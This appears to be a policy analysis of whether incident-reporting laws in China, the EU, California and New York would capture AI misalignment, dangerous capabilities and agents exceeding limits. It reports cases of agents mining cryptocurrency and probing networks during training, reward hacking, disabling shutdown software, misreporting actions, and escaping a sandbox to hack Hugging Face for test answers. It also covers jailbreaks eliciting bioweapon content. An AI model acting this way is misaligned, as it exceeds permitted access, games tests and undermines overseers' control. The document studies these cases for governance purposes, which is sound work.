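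Under California's SB 53, the definition that governs a developer's duty to report a theft of weights covers only thefts that lead to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues also include property damage, but that wording comes from the part of the law that protects whistleblowers. A theft that causes the developer large financial losses but injures nobody is therefore not reportable as a theft of weights.

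The 24-hour rules apply only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, even though they concern an imminent risk rather than a past injury. An imminent risk can shorten the deadline for a report the developer already owes, but it cannot create a duty to report by itself.

The EU's exception for fundamental rights is also of limited use. Gomez and colleagues point out that a company would first have to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would breach each one, and then find signs of a breach in its own data. This might work for a hiring system that rejects applicants because of their ethnicity, but it would be much harder to apply to a model that hides its mistakes from the engineers testing it.

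The harm requirement also fits poorly with California's stated reasons for the law. The legislature found that incident reporting would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A capability usually emerges before anyone uses it to hurt people, so a report made after the harm may come too late for an early response. The law requires the state to review the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of "critical safety incident."

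However, there are good reasons to make harm a condition for reporting. A death is much easier to recognize than a worrying tendency, so companies and regulators are less likely to disagree about whether a report was due. The requirement also keeps the number of reports manageable, which is difficult under China's duty to report illegal content.

Gomez and colleagues propose requiring a report before harm occurs, but only when three conditions hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single company or agency can see both the cause and the resulting damage. For example, a developer might see its model help a user with a biological weapon but could not see what the user did next. The proposal's precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even a single case of smallpox.

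They also designed their own procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response, and tried it on ten cases. Theft of model weights, loss of control by the developer and help with weapons of mass destruction would each trigger a response even without confirmed harm. The procedure escalated five cases, marked two for an alert, including one of "strategic misalignment" by an autonomous agent, and discarded three. One of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they class as a near miss. This suggests that even a procedure designed to catch near misses can discard a serious one, though it does not prove their point about the EU and California, which rests on the text of the laws.

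Even when harm has happened, it may be too small to require a report. In the earlier example of a hospital attacked with a chatbot's code, SB 53 would not require the chatbot's developer to report the attack, because nobody was injured and the loss of 6 million yuan was far below $1 billion. It is less clear whether the EU's rule would require a report. The hospital can presumably restore its system, so the disruption is not irreversible, but the loss might count as serious harm to property.

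Reporting rules can also miss small harms that add up. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to "a single incident," and Gomez and colleagues find nothing in SB 53 that counts related incidents together. The EU's AI Act mentions risks that spread widely but has no working method for detecting a pattern. One of the paper's examples is a wave of sexual deepfakes from xAI's chatbot Grok, which at its peak produced about 6,700 images an hour without the consent of the people shown. The combined harm was severe, even though each image might rank as a moderate harm. An AI agent that made minor break-ins at thousands of companies would raise the same problem. The EU already addresses this problem for financial firms by requiring them to combine computer incidents that share a root cause.

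### Reports received so far, and the situation elsewhere

It is too early to judge these rules by their results. California exempts individual reports from its public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymized annual summaries starting January 1, 2027, so there has been no official summary for SB 53's first year. New York's reports will also be exempt from disclosure, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, dates the new office's first annual report to 2028.

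Most countries have less in place. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public evidence up to August 31, 2026. It found that only six had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, while sixteen had them for identifying and monitoring risks.

The assessment has five tiers, from S at the top to D, and treats S and A as stable. The main criteria for incident reporting are:

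- Tier S: an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, formal arrangements for sharing information, and a published record since 2024 of authorities receiving or handling a specific AI incident. The country must also either cover near misses or have responded officially to an incident in a public database.
- Tier A: a channel, a legal duty and a published record.
- Tier B: a channel, a legal duty or an information-sharing arrangement, with no need for all of them. Published records together with official responses to incidents in a database can also be enough.

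A country can therefore reach even the top tier without covering near misses, so the figure of six is not a count of the countries that cover them. It implies that at least six governments have published something about a specific AI incident, though the information may not have come from a developer's report.

The appendix includes China in the sample but does not give its rating. On these criteria, the reporting duty in China's Interim Measures would probably earn at least Tier B because it is a legal duty specific to AI. Even that is debatable, because the World Internet Conference defines an AI incident by consequences such as injury, disruption of infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property, and a banned sentence may cause none of these. China's cybersecurity measures would not count because the assessment excludes general cybersecurity rules.

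Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent and foreign organizations such as SaferAI. The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the World Internet Conference, so its members were assessing their own country along with 23 others. Readers can check the assessment against its published criteria, but a "no" means only that the researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched.

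*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the EU and 19 other places that do not host a leading AI developer. Only 22% of the provisions it found were in binding law, and reporting duties mostly used channels that governments had built for other purposes. It also repeats the criticism that California and the EU do not require near misses to be reported. Two of its authors also worked on the paper by Gomez and colleagues, so this is not independent confirmation.

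### The four sets of rules side by side

The table shows the position in December 2026. China and the EU each have two duties, which the table separates where they differ.

| | China | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of public generative AI services; network operators for cybersecurity incidents | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk; providers of high-risk systems | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
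| Trigger | Illegal content or illegal use; cybersecurity incidents above set levels | A "serious incident" | A "critical safety incident" | Same definition as California |
| Must harm have happened? | Not for illegal content or use; yes for cybersecurity incidents | Yes, except for breaches of fundamental rights | Yes, except for some deception of the developer | Same as California |
| Deadline | None stated for illegal content or use; 1 to 4 hours for cybersecurity incidents | Models: "without undue delay," with deadlines from 2 days under the voluntary Code; high-risk systems: 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
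| Recipient | "Relevant departments," most obviously the CAC; for cybersecurity incidents, usually the provincial cyberspace office | Models: AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; high-risk systems: market surveillance authorities | Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases | Office in the Department of Financial Services; police or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
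| Maximum penalty | Illegal content or use: suspension of the service, or penalties under other laws; cybersecurity incidents: 10 million yuan for a company | Models: 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| Status | In force since August 2023 for generative AI services and November 2025 for the cybersecurity measures | Models: in force since August 2025; high-risk systems: postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

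## Whether misalignment found in training or testing would be reported

A content rule is least likely to help when a model misbehaves before release and writes nothing unlawful. Chinese developers have published accounts of such cases, so the reporting rules can be tested against real events.

### Two Chinese cases

An Alibaba-linked team was using reinforcement learning to train ROME, a model meant to carry out software tasks as an agent. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised a burst of alerts early one morning about traffic from the training servers. Some of it looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some like cryptocurrency mining.

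The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as a wrong network setting or an intruder. But the alerts kept coming back at irregular intervals over several training runs. The team compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that they matched episodes in which the model was using tools and running code. The model had opened a connection to an outside computer and had used some of the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either of these things, and its tasks did not require them.

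The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of the training, but this is an interpretation, since the logs record what the model did, not why. The team then built training examples in which an agent meets a hidden security risk and chooses the safe action. Digital Trends' *Chinese AI agents are learning the same bad habits* reports that security systems "caught and stopped" the agent. This sounds more orderly than the team's own account, in which alerts recurred before anyone knew the cause.

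*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes less dramatic failures on the platform where DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. Some agents searched for leftover answers or existing solutions instead of solving their assigned problem. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. One attempt to get at protected files damaged a file system and forced it to shut down. Other agents crashed machines through ordinary mistakes, which is a reliability problem rather than misalignment.

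DeepSeek responded with access controls, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these solve only part of the problem. The company's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists containing misbehavior by "increasingly capable agents" among the main bottlenecks in training at this scale. Other developers have the same problem. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to repair faulty software but instead found the published fix and worked from it.

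### How the developers noticed

A filter for harmful text would not have helped in either case. ROME's team learned of the problem from network traffic and then had to work out that the model was responsible. If the team had blamed a wrong setting and changed it, the alerts might have stopped without anyone learning what the model had done.

Reward hacking is harder to notice because the agent may still give a correct answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that checks on the final output cannot reliably show whether an agent solved a task as intended. Somebody has to examine the steps the agent took, which is difficult when one unit of DeepSeek's platform creates about 3 million isolated test environments a day. Huang and colleagues do not report how often agents cheated, so it is unclear how much cheating the company missed.

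Some of the monitoring that China recommends for public services would also help detect misalignment during training and testing. TC260's emergency response guide advises providers to monitor system traffic, and ROME's behavior was discovered through that kind of monitoring.

### Why China's rules did not require a report

Once the developers knew, the Interim Measures did not oblige them to tell anyone. There are two independent reasons for this.

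One obstacle to reporting is that the measures exclude organizations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. ROME was still in training when the alerts arrived, and the DeepSeek agents were working on exercises. DeepSeek is a slightly harder case because it also runs a public chatbot, which makes it a provider. Its duties as a provider probably don't extend to what it finds in its own laboratory, because the measures govern services to the public and an unreleased model is not yet part of one, though an official could argue otherwise.

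The other reason is that Article 14 covers only illegal content and illegal activity by a user, which leaves out other misconduct by the model itself. When an agent looks for an answer in the wrong place, it has produced no illegal content, and no user has done anything illegal. ROME's mining seems closer to the kind of conduct a regulator would want to know about, but no user asked for it. The commands an agent writes might count as content because they are generated text, but they would rarely be illegal under Article 4, which prohibits content for what it expresses, such as incitement to subvert the state.

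Either reason is enough on its own. If ROME had written a call to overthrow the government during training, the text would have been illegal, but the exclusion would still have applied. If it had mined cryptocurrency after it was launched as a public service, the measures would have covered the service, but there would have been no illegal content or illegal use to report.

| | Model still in the laboratory | Model offered to the public |
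|---|---|---|
| Misbehavior without unlawful output or use | No duty to report | No duty to report |
| Unlawful output | No duty to report | Duty to report |

In October 2026, the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017, a public model already in wide use. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled software intended to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The research exclusion did not apply to a model in public use, but the reporting rules still did not cover this behavior, because disabling a shutdown program is not illegal content and Fangcun, which tested the model from outside, is not its provider. Removing the exclusion would therefore achieve little by itself. Laboratories would have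 to report banned sentences from training runs, but they still would not have to report an agent like ROME.

The cybersecurity incident measures are a more promising route, since they can apply to systems that are not open to the public. ROME misused real servers, but the harm would have had to reach a reporting threshold, such as direct losses of 5 million yuan. ROME's team mentions inflated costs but gives no amount, and only extensive mining would have cost that much. The alerts may also have come before November 2025, when the measures took effect.

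The team had a duty to tell the police about a suspected crime, so it had more reason to contact the authorities while it suspected an intruder than after it learned that its own model was responsible.

### The same cases in California and the EU

Suppose the same things had happened at a frontier developer in California. ROME is almost certainly too small to count as a frontier model under SB 53, but a larger model could behave in the same way. California's law has better coverage than China's because it applies before release, but it might not require a report in this case. Nobody died or was injured, so only the clause on deception might apply, and that clause has several conditions.

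| Condition | ROME | DeepSeek's agents |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | Doubtful | Plausible for some attempts |
| This happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior | Yes | Yes |
| It demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |

ROME exceeded the limits set for it, but that is not the same as deceiving someone. The team lists concealment and log tampering among the behaviors it wants to prevent, but gives no example of ROME doing either. Some of DeepSeek's agents tried to forge requests, which is closer to deception.

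The exception for tests would not excuse either developer, because both were giving their agents ordinary tasks to train them or measure their skills and did not expect the misbehavior. It would cover a developer that ran a test like Fangcun's, which is designed to see whether a model will resist control. If the developer caught the model lying to avoid a shutdown, it would not have to report the result. GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions in OpenAI's internal tests. Even if the risk was high enough, the reporting clause could apply only if OpenAI had not designed those tests to bring out deception.

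There are sensible reasons for this exception. Developers provoke deception in order to study it, and a duty to report every instance they provoke could produce a flood of reports or discourage the testing. Behavior outside such tests may also be better evidence. Fangcun cautioned that the DeepSeek model often appeared to recognize that it was being evaluated, so the results might not reflect normal use. But the exception also covers much of what a company would find by looking hard for deception, and companies that never look may find none.

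The condition on catastrophic risk is the main obstacle. Mining cryptocurrency or copying a software fix does not suggest that a model will contribute to harm on the scale the law describes. In Reuters' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, said that the Chinese examples Reuters had collected were not particularly dangerous at current capability levels, but that misbehavior becomes more competent and harder to respond to as agents improve. His first point supports California's decision not to require a report of every misbehavior, but the decision also means that the state would not learn about early, harmless versions of dangerous behavior. New York's law would have the same results.

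The EU's rule would probably not produce a report either. Article 2 of the AI Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Even if the reporting duty for models with systemic risk applied, neither case clearly led to one of the results that make an incident "serious." ROME's use of the team's processors might count as harm to property, but hardly as serious harm. DeepSeek temporarily lost a file system, but this did not disrupt critical infrastructure.

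The voluntary Code of Practice is a little more helpful. Gomez and colleagues note that it treats loss of control as one of four high-risk domains, alongside mass-casualty weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and large-scale manipulation. A company that signed it would have to assess the risk that ROME's behavior revealed. The company might decide that the connection to an outside computer was a serious cybersecurity breach, reportable within five days, but it could also reasonably decide otherwise. The proposal by Gomez and colleagues for reports before harm occurs would not resolve whether the company had to report, because they have in mind dangers that a developer sees in production use, after internal testing.

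### Whether publication and informal contact are enough

Reporting rules may matter less if developers publish what they find, as DeepSeek did. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is listed as an author on the paper about the training platform. On September 23, 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI covered the paper in *DeepSeek新论文公开Agent训练！梁文锋署名* (克雷西, 2026), under a section heading that translates as "The agents learned to cheat." Concordia AI also listed DeepSeek's work against reward hacking among the subjects of its October 15 newsletter. Officials could have learned about the problem from these public sources.

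Publication can do much more than a mandatory report to help engineers learn from one another's failures. DeepSeek's paper shows other developers what the company's agents tried and which controls it added, whereas reports under SB 53 are short and confidential.

Publication is less useful for containing a failure. Huang and colleagues describe experience with a platform that has served every model from DeepSeek V3.2, from 2025, to V4.1. They don't date the individual episodes, so some of the behavior could have been many months old when the paper appeared. The ROME team published after it had identified the cause and prepared new training data. These delays did little harm, but a similar delay could be disastrous if a model were still gaining access to outside systems.

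The company must also be willing to publish. The team behind ROME recognized that the mining created "clear legal and reputational exposure," and another company might well have omitted it. The public record cannot show how often this happens. Reuters examined more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models showed behavior such as deception or self-replication. Most were controlled experiments, many designed to expose failures, so they reveal much less about what developers see in their own training runs. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that incidents in China "might not be publicly reported." Outside testing supplies only a little of the missing information, since Fangcun's was an unusual case of a Chinese group publicly assessing a Chinese model.

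Developers might instead tell regulators privately. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance interviewed Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law. The interview, as quoted in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, describes Chinese regulation of frontier AI as depending mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government." The regulation does not require regular red teaming.

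If "timely reporting" means reporting under the existing legal duties, it would not have covered ROME or DeepSeek's agents. If it means that officials expect researchers to report voluntarily, it could be quite effective, because a phone call can be faster than a formal report and does not have to fit a legal definition. But a researcher who says nothing breaks no reporting rule, and officials have no missed deadline to ask about.

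There is some evidence that government bodies learn things about Chinese models that the public does not. In July 2025, CAICT, a research academy under the industry ministry (MIIT), published safety evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. ChinAI notes that most of CAICT's reported test results are anonymous, so CAICT presumably knows more than it publishes. It has invited companies to register their models for the 2026 round of tests. This is useful contact between developers and the state, but testing a model's present behavior would not necessarily reveal what it did during training.

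Neither the ROME team nor Huang and colleagues mention telling an authority about the behavior they describe. They may still have done so, since technical papers rarely record conversations with officials. But the ROME team describes the episode in a section on how it assembled its training data, and the remedy it describes is better data. Voluntary reporting would have required the same engineers to also see the episode as something the government needed to know about.

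## Whether a dangerous capability would be reported

A dangerous capability may not set off any alarm, because it is a property of a model and not an event like ROME's cryptocurrency mining, which set off a firewall. A model that could help someone plan a cyberattack looks like any other until somebody asks it for that help. Its developer usually discovers the ability by testing for it, and an authority learns of it only if it runs its own tests or the developer discloses the result.

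Article 14 of China's Interim Measures does little to get a dangerous capability reported, because a test result is neither illegal content nor illegal use. But China also examines public chatbots before launch, in a procedure called model filing, and officials could in principle learn from that examination what a model can do.

### How model filing works

Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could influence public opinion or mobilize people. This covers typical chatbots and image generators. The article is short and makes the process sound like paperwork. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, describes something more demanding, based on official documents and on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through it. The steps are roughly these:

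1. The company enters its algorithm in a registry that China created in 2022 for recommendation algorithms. This is largely a formality.
2. If the product is open to the public, a second and more thorough filing follows. The company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labeling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The company creates test accounts so that the provincial cyberspace authorities can try the model before launch. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced these tests to other agencies.
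4. If the testers are not satisfied, the company retrains the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
5. The authorities announce the successful filing. They seem to stay in touch with the company after launch, much as they do with online platforms.

The lawyers contradicted one another on some points, such as whether provincial officials run tests themselves or just forward the documents to Beijing. One lawyer said it is not really possible to fail, because a company can always adjust its model and try again, though some companies may have to keep doing this for a long time. The CAC had listed 190 successful filings by August 2024. It does not publish the unsuccessful ones, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials objected to a model, or why.

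Scholars disagree about whether this is a registration or a license. Angela Huyue Zhang, whom Bit Wise quotes, writes that many companies only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan believes regulators have treated the process more like licensing, withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The difference matters for dangerous capabilities because officials who grant licenses have a reason to question the model itself, not just register what the company chose to write about it. The interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots. Zhang's description fits the older algorithm registry well, and since the two filings exist side by side, the scholars may partly be describing different filings.

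The interviews took place between April and June 2024, when the procedure was already changing. One lawyer said that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering a thorough review for high-risk models only. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process. Zhang and colleagues, writing in 2026, still describe a legal requirement for providers to register their models and pass an assessment before release, but the practice may have changed considerably since the interviews. If the CAC did begin to sort models by risk, the chance of a dangerous capability being reported would depend heavily on whether "high risk" meant a model with dangerous skills or one with a large audience.

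### What the testers ask

The CAC does not publish its questions. All the insiders who spoke to Bit Wise agreed that content security would be "front and center."

The companies' own test questions have the same emphasis. They must cover the national standard's 31 risks, none of which names weapons or attack code. TC260's 2024 requirements also called for at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of those sampled. But these questions had to cover only two groups of risks, one for political and otherwise illegal content and one for discrimination, so a company could meet the requirement without asking its model about nerve agents.

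Officials may well ask about weapons anyway. A censor and a biosecurity specialist would both want a chatbot to refuse to explain how to make a bomb, and this is the clearest overlap between China's content rules and dangerous capabilities. Refusals are useful because they stop many people who would not try very hard to get around them. The censor can end the test at a refusal, since that is the correct answer. But the specialist and the authority that receives the result still don't know whether the model could have given a useful answer.

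### Chinese tests outside the filing process

Some Chinese institutions do test for dangerous capabilities. CAICT's risk ratings of 15 open-source models came from tests of how they handle code, and it published the full results in November 2025. The tests covered both malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the main findings on misuse were:

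- People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.
- 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes.
- The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks, which are requests worded to get around safeguards.
- When asked to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, the models resisted 53.7% of the time.

These numbers are much closer to what a security specialist needs than a political reliability score is. But they mix ability with willingness, because a model that failed to write attack code could have refused or lacked the skill. Since each success does show ability, the 32.7% is better read as a minimum for what the models could do without safeguards.

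CAICT has not published this kind of result consistently. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, included topics such as a model's "appeal for power," but ChinAI found that later updates were narrower. The update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, models' tendency to make things up. In February 2026, CAICT released a second version of the benchmark that adds deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains. The tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new topics, and it is unclear when CAICT will test the rest, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT has observed that foreign evaluations tend to emphasize frontier risks, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

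University and laboratory researchers have gone further in testing whether models can hack. In late 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and two partner institutions tested seven leading models on simulated networks with several machines and real defenses. The models managed some simple tasks, but none got past defenses such as web application firewalls. The researchers concluded that the models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks, though this conclusion applies only to models of that time.

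Concordia AI tracks both Chinese and foreign models on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarizes the platform's early results, in which the highest Risk Index score rose over one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. The GPT and Claude families scored consistently low even though they include some of the most capable models, so safeguards evidently lower a model's score. In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, it reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so a change of method might explain part of the jump.

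Developers know more about their models than any outside tester, but few Chinese developers publish what they find. An earlier count by Concordia AI found that three out of thirteen had published risk evaluations, though this may be out of date. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without releasing the results. In July 2025, Chinese companies updated their voluntary safety commitments, and five companies that had not signed the 2024 version joined. The companies promised to strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields," but they can keep this promise without telling anyone that a model failed.

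### Why a refusal does not show what a model can do

If two models refuse every request for attack code, a refusal test gives them the same score, even if one cannot write such code and the other can write it very well. They are equally safe on their developers' websites, but not once the developers publish the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it without the company's filters, and retrain it until it stops refusing. The keyword lists, monitoring staff and account bans that Chinese rules require apply only to the hosted service, not to a copy on someone else's computer.

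Testers have to get past a model's refusals to find out what it can do. In frontier AI safety policies, developers commit to safeguards at set capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that these policies call for evaluations designed to draw out a model's full capabilities. American and British government testers took a similar approach in July 2026, when they examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) explains that the testers switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models used for comparison, so that refusals would not hide those models' maximum ability.

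*China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Kimi K3 still completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The network was deliberately vulnerable and the testers had given the model initial access, so this does not mean that it could break into a well-defended company. But one success is enough to show that the model can carry out a serious attack, and an examiner who only counted refusals would not have learned this. Moonshot later released the weights.

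Researchers in China know about this gap. According to a summary of their paper in AI Safety in China, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University write that the country lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models or track their spread. They see no urgent need to regulate such models yet, but warn that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this. They propose a permanent assessment center that would bring together companies, safety experts and regulators, and stricter treatment for highly capable models that could seriously threaten the public if misused.

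### The misuse of Moonshot's Kimi models

In July 2026, the security company Mindgard found that it could get two of Moonshot's Kimi models, K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss biological weapons and killings by using jailbreaks, instructions that lead a model to ignore its safeguards. Mindgard did not establish whether the answers would have worked. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying a BBC report in *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, Mindgard notified Moonshot on July 27, sent more information about a week later and published its findings on September 12. Moonshot asked for further details only after the BBC had contacted it. It then opened an internal review, welcomed the independent assessment, and told Mindgard that the models usually refused such requests in its own tests.

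Even if Moonshot had responded at once, it is unclear whether it would have had to tell the Chinese authorities. An answer about weapons might count as illegal content, but a weakness that lets someone obtain such answers is not itself content, and Article 14 does not mention weaknesses. A company could fix the weakness without any authority learning how much information about biological weapons the model could provide.

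Real attackers are also using Chinese models. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned about ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to automate cyberattacks. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that criminals had used it since at least August, and that some intrusions went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. ARTEX can run on several models, including Kimi, but the FBI found that attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because these showed no observable guardrails when users presented their requests as penetration testing, the authorized probing of a system's defenses. So the alert is stronger evidence about DeepSeek than about Kimi.

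Misuse like this is where Article 14 could do the most good, because breaking into a bank's network is plainly illegal. If a provider discovers that a customer of its Chinese service is doing it, the provider must report the customer, and the authorities would learn something about the model as well. But the provider may have little chance of discovering it:

- The requests may look like ordinary security work, as they did in the FBI's description.
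- Attackers may be using someone else's account. Amazon observed ARTEX agents stealing credentials for AI models on a large scale and using them to pay for further thefts.
- Attackers may be running a downloaded copy, in which case no provider sees the requests at all.

Ding and Anderson point out in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings. The attackers most likely to be dangerous can therefore avoid the one rule that might expose them.

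Moonshot responded to fears about hacking mainly by changing its next model. On October 24 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without these precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. Nobody had independently verified the results. The approach suits open weights better than refusals do because a user cannot unlock a skill the model never learned, although a determined user could still try to teach it the skill afterward.

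The effect was also fairly small next to the model's overall improvement. Colville notes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored 33 on the same test. Filtering lowered the new model's score by 9.5 points, but it still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Moonshot's team concluded that better coding data in general had improved its cyber skills. When Moonshot released the weights on November 5, the evaluator Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro the highest score of any open-weight model on its cybersecurity benchmarks and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds.

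Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing a number that made its precautions look modest. It said it aims not to release open weights that would push forward "the absolute frontier of cyber capability." This limit is weak because it rises whenever a competitor builds something more dangerous. Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored only three points higher than K3.1 Pro on one important cyber benchmark.

Other Chinese developers have become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model and that Alibaba released its newest flagship without weights. These changes came as the Ministry of Commerce was proposing to ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft could also restrict the overseas deployment of language models that officials consider "world-leading." To apply such a rule, someone would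 have to measure what a model can do. If the draft becomes law, the Chinese authorities might therefore learn more about dangerous capabilities from export control than from content control.

### What California, New York and the EU require without an incident

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, the framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities and which precautions it will take when a model crosses a threshold. New York's law will also require large developers to publish and implement a framework.

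California's law also requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and to state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. China's filing process has no equivalent requirement for internal use, because it begins only when a company wants to offer a service to the public. If OpenAI's tests of Astra in August had raised concerns about internal use, the finding would have belonged in the next summary, even though nobody had been harmed and the model was unreleased. The office might still have waited up to three months for it.

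The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Providers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must also write a safety framework before they place a model on the market. The framework should define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and the provider must estimate when its models might pass the highest tier. The provider must also decide when it will test again, based for example on computing power, stage of development or number of users. Before launch, it sends the AI Office a report on the model and its risks. The authorities can learn from this that a dangerous capability is probably coming before it exists, which is impossible under a rule based on incidents.

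The Act also applies to foreign developers that place models on the EU market, so a Chinese company could have to give the AI Office an evaluation that the CAC does not require. That evaluation would have to cover more than Moonshot's voluntary announcement about K3.1 Pro, which dealt with hacking. The Code also covers biological weapons, a subject on which Mindgard had bypassed the safeguards of earlier Kimi models.

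These disclosures depend heavily on the developers, who design most of their own tests and set their own thresholds in both China and California. A developer that tests carelessly may honestly report that it found nothing, and a short summary can leave out how hard the testers tried. Chinese officials have an advantage that SB 53 does not give California's: they get an account and can question the model themselves before the public does. They could use it to find out whether the model can write working attack code, but they would need testers who know how to ask and a reason to keep going after the model refuses.

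## Whether an AI agent acting outside its limits would be reported

An AI agent can break into a computer or leak a customer's data without writing anything that a content filter would block. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, a Chinese model went online to cheat on an American company's test, and an agent program spread through China so quickly that several government agencies issued warnings.

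### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026) recount in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local, which cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

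The intrusion was a clear loss of control, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it on its own. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it recognized that an autonomous agent had carried it out, but OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only days later. OpenAI made its role public on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026) and later asked METR and Redwood Research to assess how the agents had behaved.

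### What a Chinese developer would have had to report

If a Chinese developer had run the same test and its agents had broken into another Chinese company, the Interim Measures would have done little to bring the break-in to light. Their research exclusion would probably have applied, as it did to ROME. Even without that exclusion, Article 14 covers only illegal activity by users, and the only users would have been the developer's own testers, who had asked for attacks only inside the test environment.

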